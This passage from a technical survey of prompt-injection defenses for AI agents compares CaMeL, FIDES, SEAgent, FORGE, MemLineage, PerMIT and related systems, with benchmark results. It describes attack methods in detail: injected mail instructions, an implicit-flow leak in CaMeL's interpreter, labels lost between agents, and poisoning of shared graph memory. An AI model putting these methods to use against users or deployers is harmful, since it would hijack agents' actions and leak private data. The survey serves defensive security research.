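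In tests on eight benchmarks with three models, this version of PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defenses and tied for the lowest in 14. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.6 Luna, it reduced the success rate of the most effective attack from 100% to 8.1%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 73.8% to 72.1%. It did worse on InjecAgent, where 30.8% of the strongest attacks still worked on the same model. An automated attacker that could revise its attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

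Li and colleagues also turned parts of PACE off, using the model Qwen 3.8 27B. PASB is a benchmark of attacks on personal assistants.

| Checks | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed | PASB attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% | 41.4% |
| Path cut only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 31.0% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 64.6% | 36.7% | 0% |
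| All of PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 33.3% | 0% |

The path cut blocked the AgentDojo attacks mostly by preventing the agent from doing much. The authority check worked at least as well against these attacks and let the agent complete far more tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the full combination showed no security benefit over a simpler version.

Even the strict version requires trusting the developer to describe each tool's effects correctly, label every source and translate the user's request into the right permissions. PACE also has a separate verifier that recomputes whether each cut works, but it builds its graph with the same code and labels, so it won't catch a mistake caused by a missing label.

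### More than one minimal answer

PACE's authority check depends on deciding how much authority a request should give the agent. Least privilege calls for the smallest sufficient set of permissions, but there may be more than one such set.

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permissions that Microsoft publishes for Graph, its interface to Microsoft 365 data, and those that Google publishes for its own services. Xu describes each grant by everything it lets the agent do. A grant is minimal if it is enough for the task and no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. For example, two minimal grants let an agent read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service:

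| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

Neither is simply smaller, because the first reaches fewer services but the second allows fewer changes. A developer might prefer the first to limit leaks or the second to limit damage.

Xu found more than one minimal grant for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, depending on the type of authorization, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. The 33.3% figure comes from only 24 tasks. Xu generated all the tasks from the way the companies organize their interfaces, so the rates for real agents may be higher or lower.

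Microsoft gives most permissions a privilege level from 1 to 4, but these levels often don't distinguish between minimal permissions for the same task. For listing and creating OAuth permission grants, one minimal permission reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that programs can call) and another reaches 11, but both are level 4. In Microsoft's two main types of authorization, 67% to 74% of such pairs had the same level.

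Language models don't reliably choose the least risky grant either. Xu offered six models both minimal and larger grants and asked for the one that gave the least extra authority. They chose a minimal grant 99% of the time, but in 22% of decisions another option was no worse on any of Xu's four measures of risk and better on at least one. The measures were the number of operations, how many of them change something, the number of services, and whether the grant includes administrative powers. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

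Least authority and the smallest TCB are different goals. Least authority restricts what the agent can do, while a small TCB reduces what has to work for those restrictions to hold. If the office assistant's developer reduces the approved addresses from 50 to one, the assistant has less authority, but the developer still has to trust K, the credential store and the operating system. If the developer rewrites K as a shorter program, there is less code to trust, but the assistant's authority is unchanged. Some changes serve both goals. Taking away the assistant's ability to run commands reduces its authority and removes the sandbox around X from the TCB.

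The smallest TCB may not be unique either. To make sure the office assistant writes only to addresses the user has approved, the developer could have the user confirm the recipient of every message, which means trusting the approval screen and the user's attention. Alternatively, K could allow only addresses that the user typed, which means trusting the provenance labels and the code that assigns them. Both versions need K, the credential store, the sandbox and the operating system, but neither trusted set contains the other. Counting lines of code would favor the approval screen if it is the simpler program, but would leave out the risk that a busy user approves a message without reading the address.

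## How does tracking where data came from shrink the trusted set?

In one version of the office assistant, the reference monitor K sends mail only to addresses that the user typed, which it recognizes by their provenance labels. This is an example of information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data, works out a label for everything the agent derives from it, and checks the labels before any privileged action. Because software handles the labels, the model can stay outside the trusted computing base (TCB) for the rule about addresses.

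### One mail task with two labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a design from Microsoft. In the simplest version of its labels, every piece of data is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The operation ⊔ combines two labels:

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

If a result depends on inputs with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, its label is ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ, so it is only as trusted as its least trusted input. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context a model used, so the software gives the model's output the combined label of the whole context.

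A second kind of label protects privacy by listing who may read the data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

Suppose the user types Anna's address and asks the office assistant to send her a summary of today's mail. K allows a message only if its label is T. An ordinary agent loop would then go like this:

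1. The request enters the context, which has the label T.
2. The assistant reads the mail. Strangers can write to the mailbox, so the mail has the label U, and now the context does too.
3. The model writes a call that sends a summary to Anna. The whole call comes from a U context, so all of it is U.
4. K refuses the call.

K would block the call even if every email were harmless, because the labels record only that a stranger could have influenced the call. To complete the task safely, the software has to keep the mail away from the model that chooses the action. It can store the mail in a variable and give that model only the variable's name. The model then outputs instructions to summarize the variable's contents and send the result to Anna. A second model, which has no access to tools, writes the summary.

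| Part of the call | Label if the planning model reads the mail | Label if the mail stays in a variable |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | U | T |
| Recipient | U | T |
| Text of the message | U | U |

K can now use a finer rule that requires T for the decision and the recipient but accepts U for the text. This rule allows the second call and still blocks the first. Willison proposed this split between two models and called it the dual LLM pattern.

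### CaMeL: a program written before the agent reads anything

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL on this pattern, and presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes three main parts:

- **The privileged model** reads the user's request and writes a program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
- **The quarantined model** extracts information from untrusted text. It has no tools, and the program calls it like any other function.
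- **The interpreter** runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, which is a Python function that looks at the call, the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

An injection in an email can therefore reach only the quarantined model, where it can change the value of a variable. The agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the program takes, but can't add a branch.

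This guarantee doesn't cover the arguments of a call. When Ji and colleagues attacked CaMeL in their smart-home test, it made the right calls in the right order but gave the wrong person access to the front door. A policy that refused any ID from an untrusted message would also block the owner's request, because the daughter's real ID came in the same message.

The guarantee also weakens as the plan allows more actions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the file's text could select any of them. With CaMeL's policies turned off, an injection succeeded in two of these runs by using branches already in the plan.

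Whether the two models belong to the TCB depends on which property the system must guarantee. If the property is that a stranger's text can't add a tool call to the plan, the quarantined model is outside, since even a fully compromised one can only return a bad value. If the property is that the agent does what the user asked, the privileged model is inside because it might misread the request or contain a backdoor, even though no email can reach it. If the property is that private data goes only to permitted readers, both models can be outside, as long as the policies, the labels and the interpreter all work.

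### Leaks in the interpreter

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't always label data correctly. One leak is a classic problem that researchers described decades ago. In outline, a program that uses it looks like this:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("attacker")
```

Suppose the balance is secret and above the threshold. The first condition sets `tmp` to false and marks it as secret. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`, so the interpreter never updates that variable's label. `rich` is still true and labelled public, so the email goes out. If the balance is below the threshold, no email goes out, so the attacker learns whether the balance is above the threshold.

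An attacker can't ask the privileged model to write this program, because the model doesn't read strangers' text, so the leak is most serious if the privileged model itself is untrustworthy. It is easier to accidentally write a program that inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, after which the interpreter can treat the value as trusted.

A third problem is that outside data can get back to the privileged model. If a program fails, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter prompts the model to try again. The new attempt starts with clean labels, even though the error message that triggered it may depend on untrusted or secret data. CaMeL censors these messages to limit the problem, but without a formal guarantee. Repeated refusals can also leak a secret one bit at a time, as in the causality laundering that Chinaei describes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*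 (2026) reports a similar result for an agent with private notes. An attacker who sees the arguments of refused requests can learn about the notes, but one who sees only which tool the agent tried to use learns nothing about them in that example.

Garby and colleagues' solution is LLMbda, a small programming language whose interpreter tracks labels through every step, including retries. They used the proof assistant Lean to check a theorem called noninterference. In simple terms, noninterference means that changing the secret inputs doesn't change the probability of any public result, though it may affect whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes during a run. The developer still has to label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

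### Labels lost between agents

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator delegates work to a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

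The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. The orchestrator's program then put the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it. The notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model processed the whole sentence as a trusted request and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email. In the threat graph, this hop between agents is *SoK*'s path P5.

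Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the labels stay attached when data passes between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on MultiAgentDojo, a multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark, with five underlying models and no policies on data. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The improvement from 0.2% to zero is tiny, but the attack on the notification agent shows that an attacker who targets the loss of labels between agents can succeed. Agents complete fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, although the drop is modest for the strongest models.

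### The price of the policies

Garby and colleagues measured the drawbacks of CaMeL's policies by comparing CaMeL with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The attack counts for CaMeL include only the runs that finished.

| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks, GPT-5.2 | Attacks that succeed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed without attacks, MiMo-v2.5 | Attacks that succeed, MiMo-v2.5 |
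|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 2 of 432 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Turning on the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half. Most of the protection in these tests came from keeping untrusted text away from the planner. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a sensible plan for the task. The comparison didn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many of these attacks would have worked on one. The tests also covered only 16 tasks, and the differences between Randori and CaMeL without policies are within the margin of error.

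Costa and colleagues tested an ordinary agent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments, but attackers succeeded 152 times. Adding label checks stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 42% of tasks. FIDES, which hides untrusted data in variables, also stopped every attack and completed 50%. Its advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

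These tests rely on nearly perfect labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A developer doesn't have a list of future attacks, so they have to work out from the system itself which fields strangers can write to.

### When the labels spread too far

The agent with checks can no longer complete half its tasks because a single untrusted email makes everything after it untrusted. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this label creep and warns that it can make agents unusable without safe rules for relaxing labels. Hiding data in variables helps only if the agent can plan without seeing the data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the dual LLM pattern offers no solution when untrusted data specifies the actions. Costa and colleagues classified about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as tasks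 where the right actions depend on the data, compared with 5% of its office tasks.

FIDES partly solves this by letting the planner see a very small answer. Suppose the user asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any email proposes a meeting. The planner has the quarantined model answer only "yes" or "no", and the software enforces that format, so the answer is a single bit, too small to hold an injection. FIDES puts the format into the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text. A stranger can still cause a false "yes", and the event's details come from the same email, so the limit prevents a hijacked plan but not a fake meeting. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

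*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing strict labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source, so that labels could weaken instead of accumulating. But the TCB would then include the component that makes the estimates. If that component were another model, Christodorescu and colleagues' objections to probabilistic checks would apply to it.

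Randori instead lets its planner make explicit exceptions by "endorsing" an untrusted value, which relabels it as trusted. Without this ability, the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. Both successful attacks on Randori used an endorsement. The user had asked it to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack but also can't pay the genuine bill.

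Any person or model that can make exceptions is part of the TCB. In Randori, that is the planning model, because the proof doesn't rule out that it endorses too much. The damage it can do is limited because it chooses the endorsements before it sees any untrusted data, and because endorsing a value as trustworthy doesn't make private data public. In a system that asks for approval, the user is part of the TCB, and Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to fatigue.

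### SEAgent: rules about paths

Ji and colleagues' defense, SEAgent, labels components instead of individual values. Each tool has five labels, which record whether it acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive it is; whether its results are trusted; and whether they are private. A retrieval store has labels for trust and privacy, and an agent has one for trust. A language model proposes the labels and a person corrects them.

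A policy describes a path in the graph that SEAgent builds during a run, and what to do when that path appears. For example, one policy blocks any path from an untrusted retrieval store, through any number of steps, to a tool with more than low sensitivity. In the office assistant, it would block R→C→S. Another covers paths that start at an untrusted agent, so it catches the confused deputy attack on the smart lock even though the agent that opens the door is trusted.

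SEAgent checks policies from most to least specific and applies the first match. A policy can allow the action, block it or ask the user, who can choose "always allow this pattern". That choice creates a permanent rule, so one careless approval keeps a route open for later attacks. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the action, so a missing policy leaves a route open, just as a missing edge in a hand-drawn threat graph does.

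IsolateGPT isolates tools from one another under a central planner. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an agent with no defense, 0.82% against IsolateGPT, and 0% against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on an extended version of the InjecAgent benchmark. When Ji and colleagues fed poisoned documents to IsolateGPT's central planner, between 43% and 55% of those attacks succeeded.

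They measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank. A call counted as correct if the tool and its arguments matched the expected answer. A false alarm was a harmless task that the defense treated as an attack.

| Tools needed for the task | Correct, no defense | Correct, IsolateGPT | Correct, SEAgent | False alarms, IsolateGPT | False alarms, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% | 5.3% | 0% |
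| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

SEAgent appears to make almost no tasks fail here, while the label checks of FIDES and CaMeL make a large share fail. The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the difference. SEAgent's policy against indirect injection blocks any path from an untrusted external tool to a tool that writes or executes something of at least moderate sensitivity. If the developer labels the office assistant's mailbox and mail sender in the obvious way, that policy also blocks the summary for Anna. API-Bank seems to contain few tasks of this kind, since SEAgent raised only two false alarms there.

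Both false alarms involved Wikipedia, whose results were labeled untrusted. Ji and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could avoid them by labeling Wikipedia as trusted. But almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this change would also open a route for attackers.

SEAgent's assumptions also add components to its TCB. Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted supplier, that the agent in a single-agent system is itself trusted, and that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to. The first assumption excludes many public MCP servers.

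SEAgent's threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the system's design and tools, but the main evaluation uses the attacks that come with the benchmarks, not an attacker who adapts to SEAgent. Rewording an injection wouldn't help much because the policies don't depend on its text. An adaptive attacker would instead look for a path with no policy, a tool with the wrong label or a chain of low-sensitivity tools that together cause harm. The 0% figure doesn't measure how hard it would be to find one of these.

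### FORGE: the user's policy as a program

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* gives the developer more freedom in writing the policy. Its system, FORGE, records each message, tool call and tool result as an event, together with the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules in Datalog, such as this one:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
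```

As in the office assistant's rule for leaks, `Tainted` and `HasSecret` spread from each event to every event that depends on it. FORGE blocks any action that the rules both allow and deny.

FORGE's declared TCB consists of the code that intercepts actions, the code that records dependencies and the reference monitor that evaluates the policy. It excludes the agent's model. FORGE guarantees that no action runs if the policy denies it, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and gives the policy accurate facts. It intercepts actions by wrapping the libraries that agents use for tools and web requests, so code that opens a raw network connection bypasses it. By Lampson's definition, Python and those libraries are also in the TCB.

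The policy must also be correct, because FORGE enforces a mistaken policy just as strictly as a correct one. Suppose a developer labels the office assistant's retrieval store as trusted because it holds company documents, but forgets that it also indexes incoming mail. A stranger's text would then reach a privileged action even though every check worked as designed. A language model can translate written requirements into Datalog, but it may omit a condition or invent one. The paper recommends checking that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement. Software can also search the rules for contradictions, but neither check would reveal a source that nobody mentioned.

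In a small test, an agent summarized a document that contained an injection. It leaked top-secret data in all five runs when its only defense was a prompt forbidding leaks, and in none with FORGE. Enforcing a policy can also help an agent complete its tasks. On simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5%. The gain came from tasks in which FORGE blocked at least one action.

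The paper also measures the drawbacks of different policies on the same system, using AgentDojo and GPT-4o. One policy copies FIDES and refuses consequential calls once the context contains untrusted text. The other, which the paper calls a provenance policy, checks for each action whether the user requested the effect and whether the target came from an acceptable source. PACE's authority check is similar. All the agents in the table also use a simple built-in defense that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

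| Added defense | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 seconds |
| FORGE, FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 seconds |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 seconds |

Without the built-in defense either, the agent completed 79.0% of tasks and 25.2% of attacks succeeded. The provenance policy is almost as secure as the FIDES policy and lets the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks, though task completion is still about 21 points lower than with no added defense. The comparison may be unfair to FIDES because it used AgentDojo's standard agent, which probably couldn't hide data in variables as FIDES does. It also used a fixed set of attacks.

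The provenance policy takes more work to write because a rule about acceptable targets has to fit what each tool does, while a general rule about untrusted contexts applies to any tool. FORGE needs the whole policy before the agent starts, so it can't adjust to a request the developer didn't foresee.

### False content in a permitted action

All these systems check what the agent does, so none can guarantee that its answers are true. In the mail task, an attacker could write an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The plan stays the same and Anna is still the recipient, so K sends her a blank message. The attacker could also make the model write that a deadline has moved. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require the text to be trusted, but that would block every summary of a stranger's email.

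Similar cases appear in several evaluations. Garby and colleagues report that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original tests. One replaced the instructions in a document that the user told the agent to follow, and the other counted as an attack only because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word. With FORGE, the attacks that still affected the outcome changed only the agent's final reply, which FORGE didn't check in that test.

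FIDES keeps the label on the final answer, so an app could warn the user that outside text influenced the answer. An assistant that mostly reads strangers' mail would show that warning on most of its answers.

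## How can memory and retrieval stores be kept out of the trusted set?

Text can enter an agent's memory in one session and influence a tool call weeks later, during a different task or for a different user. Labels often don't last that long. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that FIDES drops its labels at the end of each run, so a summary the agent saved during the run comes back with no record of where its contents came from.

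If a security check accepts whatever is in a store, the store belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB), along with everyone and everything that can write to it. To keep the store out of the TCB, the check has to work even when an attacker has written some of the entries.

### One note in two sessions

Suppose the office assistant's reference monitor, K, allows mail to addresses in the assistant's own notes, so that the user doesn't have to retype them. With the work split between a morning and an afternoon session, as before, an attack could go like this:

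1. **Write.** On Monday morning, a stranger's email gives a new accounts address for Birch, one of the company's suppliers. The assistant summarizes the mail and saves a note with Birch's name and the new address.
2. **Storage.** The note is in the assistant's own words and doesn't mention the email, which the user may since have deleted.
3. **Recall.** On Thursday afternoon, the user asks the assistant to send Birch a signed contract. The software loads the note into the context.
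4. **Tool call.** The model writes a message to the address in the note. K finds the address among the assistant's notes and lets the message go.

A filter on Thursday's input would find nothing, because the only new text is the user's own request. A filter on Monday's mail could have caught the attack only when the mail arrived, and a change of address looks like ordinary business. A digital signature on the note doesn't help either, because the assistant did write the note.

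Ouyang and Hou tested a similar case with a document from an outside vendor. In one session, the agent saved a summary of the document to memory. In the next, it read only that summary before proposing an email. When signatures were the only defense, the summary counted as trusted and the email went out.

### A false relation in shared memory

An attacker may need only one ordinary message to plant such an entry. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) attacks graph memory, a long-term memory that stores facts as entities, such as people or products, joined by relations. Several users may share one memory. The attacker has a normal user account and cannot see or edit the memory or change another user's question.

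The message works only if the memory software extracts a relation from it, attaches that relation to the right entity, and returns it when someone else asks a related question. A plain false statement often fails at one of these steps. ShadowMerge uses a false relation that has the same entity and type as a true one but a different value. In the office assistant, Birch would end up with two accounts addresses. The memory software keeps both, and the model has to choose between them.

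Luo and colleagues tested agents that used Mem0, a popular memory framework, on three sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeed, plain false statement | Attacks that succeed, ShadowMerge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 35.0% | 94.5% |
| Shopping recommendations (WebShop) | 44.1% | 90.0% |
| Simulated workplace tools (ToolEmu) | 7.6% | 97.0% |
| Average | 28.9% | 93.8% |

The best of the earlier attacks they adapted averaged 43.5%. On the workplace tasks, an attack counted as successful only if the attacker's value ended up in the arguments of a tool call, as happens with the contract for Birch. The agents still answered 97.3% of unrelated questions correctly, down from 98.4% before the attack, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything. In a smaller test on ten of the workplace cases, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against Graphiti, another graph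 memory, and 92% against Mem0.

Luo and colleagues also tried having a model reword the attacker's message before the agent stored it. On a sample of 30 cases, the attack's average success rate was 91.3% both with and without the rewording. A good paraphrase keeps the entity, the relation and the value, which are all the attack needs.

These were controlled tests with small memories, usually about 20 earlier interactions. The agent had typically received just one genuine message about the target before the false one arrived, so the attack might work less well against a fact that many users had repeated. Luo and colleagues recommend recording where each relation came from and checking whether its writer has authority over that subject, but they did not test this defense.

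### MemLineage: notes that keep their origin

Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, records the origin of every entry. When the agent saves something, the software stores:

- the text, the time and the writer, which may be the user, an agent, a tool or an outside source
- hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the source data and of the context at that moment
- a trust level: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted entries, and 3 for external
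- the entry's parents, meaning earlier entries that may have influenced it, each with a weight from 0 to 1

The software signs this record with the writer's private key and adds a hash to a log that keeps a trace of every deletion. Changing the text or the trust level later invalidates the signature.

A new entry c takes the worst trust level among the parents p whose weight w is above a threshold τ:

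trust(c) = max trust(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

The simplest weighting assigns 1 to everything the agent retrieved before writing. The stranger's email has level 3, so the note about Birch has level 3 too, and so does any later note based on it. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists through any number of rewrites if every weight along the chain is above τ.

On Thursday, MemLineage would handle the note like this:

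1. It checks the note's signature and its place in the log, and drops the note if either check fails.
2. It puts the note into the context together with its trust level.
3. When the model proposes a sensitive tool call, a gate looks for the notes that the call's arguments mention and takes the worst level among them.
4. If that level is 2 or 3, the gate doesn't let the call go ahead as written. Depending on the developer's settings, it refuses, asks the user, removes the note and has the model try again, or replaces the argument with one from an authorized source, such as a verified invoice.

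The assistant can still use the note to answer a question, because the gate checks only sensitive calls.

Most of the evaluation used fixed scripts instead of a live language model.

| Defense | Entry from an unregistered writer | Entry planted under the agent's name | Entry the agent derived from outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
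| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Each result comes from a deterministic script, so the table shows that the mechanism works as designed but not how often it fails. Ouyang and Hou also ran the vendor case with live models. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent made the harmful call in 5 of 20 runs without a defense and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

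The checks add little delay. Saving an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7, while a call to a language model usually takes at least 100. Producing the proof that an entry is in the log could add a noticeable delay in a large store, because it took 18 times as long with 256 entries as with 16. Ouyang and Hou describe this growth as logarithmic, but their two measurements look closer to proportional. At that rate, a proof from a log of 100,000 entries would take over 0.1 seconds.

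### When a parent is missing

If an entry has no parent above the threshold, MemLineage treats it as trusted. Ouyang and Hou show three ways in which this default lets an attack through:

- The agent saves a note without recording the untrusted text behind it.
- The untrusted parent has a weight of 0.2, which is below a threshold of 0.3.
- The weights shrink as the agent keeps rewriting the text. If the first rewrite gets 0.9 and each later one gets 30% less than the one before, the fifth gets 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22.

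Low weights can arise when a second language model estimates how much each parent mattered. Those estimates may reduce false alarms, but they put the second model in the trusted computing base (TCB). Giving every parent a weight of 1 avoids having to trust that model.

The list of parents must still be complete, and the published software fills it automatically from the agent's most recent retrieval. An agent that read a stranger's document, then looked up a harmless note, and then saved a summary of both might therefore record only the note as a parent. Developers can have MemLineage refuse any sensitive call that relies on an entry without parents, but this also blocks reminders that the user dictated directly.

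With MemLineage, the contents of memory are outside the TCB for sensitive calls. The TCB instead includes the MemLineage code, the process it runs in, the signing keys and the list of registered writers. Shared memory also needs a rule for whose entries may affect whose actions, because MemLineage treats what users type as trusted and the ShadowMerge attacker is a user. The signature can identify which user wrote an entry, but the developer has to set the rule.

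### PerMIT: approval of the exact value

*PerMIT* avoids estimating influence by keeping untrusted memory away from the model that acts. Like CaMeL, it has a protected model that acts and a quarantined reader for untrusted text. The protected model receives only a handle, a name that reveals nothing about the value it stands for. The contract for Birch would go like this:

1. On Monday, the software stores the email as untrusted. The reader's summary of it is untrusted too.
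2. On Thursday, the protected model asks for Birch's address and gets a handle. It would get the same handle if the reader had found nothing.
3. The model calls the mail tool with the handle as the recipient.
4. A confirmation gate shows the user the actual address, its source and the original request.
5. If the user approves, the message can go out, and the software saves an approved copy of the address for use with the mail tool. The original entry stays untrusted.

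The paper proves two theorems about this design and checks them in Lean:

- **Action integrity.** Every argument of a sensitive tool call is either exactly what the user typed or a value the user approved, in exactly that form, for that tool.
- **Reasoning integrity.** Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting state, typed input, random choices and schedule, but different untrusted content. Let D be the full record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and B the protected model's behavior. Then D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) implies B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

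In other words, hidden text can affect the protected model only by changing what the gate displays or what the user decides there.

The theorems depend on a trusted computing base that includes the interpreter enforcing these rules, the trusted command channel and other input channels, the display and logging software, and the configuration. They require that labels reflect the true source, stored entries never change, and the screen shows the real value. Action integrity also assumes that users mean what they approve. Lean checked a mathematical model of the interpreter, so a bug in the deployed software could still break the guarantee.

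Neither theorem covers timing, a compromised interpreter or the truth of an approved value. Action integrity covers the arguments of a call, not whether the model should have made it. Approvals are reusable and aren't tied to a purpose, so if the user approves Birch's address for one message and a salary figure for another, the assistant could later send the salary figure to Birch without asking again.

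The paper tests PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which text planted in one session triggers an attack in a later one. The table compares PerMIT with an ordinary retrieval store and with A-MemGuard, a defense that looks for memories that lead to inconsistent reasoning.

| Agent's model | No defense | A-MemGuard | PerMIT, gate approves everything | PerMIT, same model decides at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
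| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Few attacks succeeded even when the gate approved everything, which suggests that hiding the text from the protected model accounted for much of the defense's effect. The attack success rates are all multiples of 5%, so the samples were probably small. The gate models also rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests. The paper does not show how they would perform against an attacker who kept revising the text to get their approval.

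PerMIT also has a version for shared memory, in which an entry becomes available to everyone without further approval once enough users have endorsed it. Its safety proofs are on paper only. In tests with communities of up to 90 agents and a quorum of ten endorsements, none of 12 planted injections reached that status. However, those were direct injections, and the paper acknowledges that showing reviewers an entry doesn't help them when its content is false, as a ShadowMerge relation would be.

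### Trusting the index or its labels

A document index has the same weakness as memory. In EchoLeak, for example, the attacker's email reached Copilot through its retrieval store. The developer of the office assistant could label each passage with its source and trust only the components that attach and check the labels, whereas *SoK* puts the whole indexing pipeline in the trusted set.

Suppose the property is that K never sends mail to an address taken from a stranger's text without the user's approval. The comparison below extends the reasoning of MemLineage and PerMIT to an index and doesn't come from a published test.

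| Component | If K accepts any passage | If K checks each passage's label |
|---|---|---|
| Software that collects documents and knows their source | Trusted | Trusted |
| Filter that keeps strangers' text out of the index | Trusted | Not trusted |
| Splitter that cuts documents into passages | Trusted | Not trusted, if other software compares each passage with the original before signing it |
| Database | Trusted | Not trusted to preserve text or labels, since a changed passage fails its signature check |
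| Signing key and the code that signs and checks | Not needed | Trusted |

The ranking model is outside both sets because it only chooses among stored passages. A summary can't be compared with its sources word for word, so it has to take the worst label of all the documents it was made from. The database could also return an old passage whose signature is still valid, such as one with an address that Birch no longer uses. To catch this, the check has to use a record of deletions, such as MemLineage's log.

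The collecting software should label each document by where it arrived, such as the mailbox or the folder of company manuals. If an employee copies a stranger's text into a manual, that text gets the company's label, so the people who can edit the manuals are trusted in both designs.

Labels make the trusted set smaller for actions but not for accurate answers. Accurate answers still depend on the whole pipeline and on the ranking model, which could leave out the right document. In ShadowMerge's medical tests, the attacker wanted a wrong answer and needed no tool call, so MemLineage's gate would not have stopped the attack even if the false relation had been labeled correctly. PerMIT would have required approval before the protected model could read the claim, but a user who didn't know the medicine might have approved it.

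### Entries from before the labels

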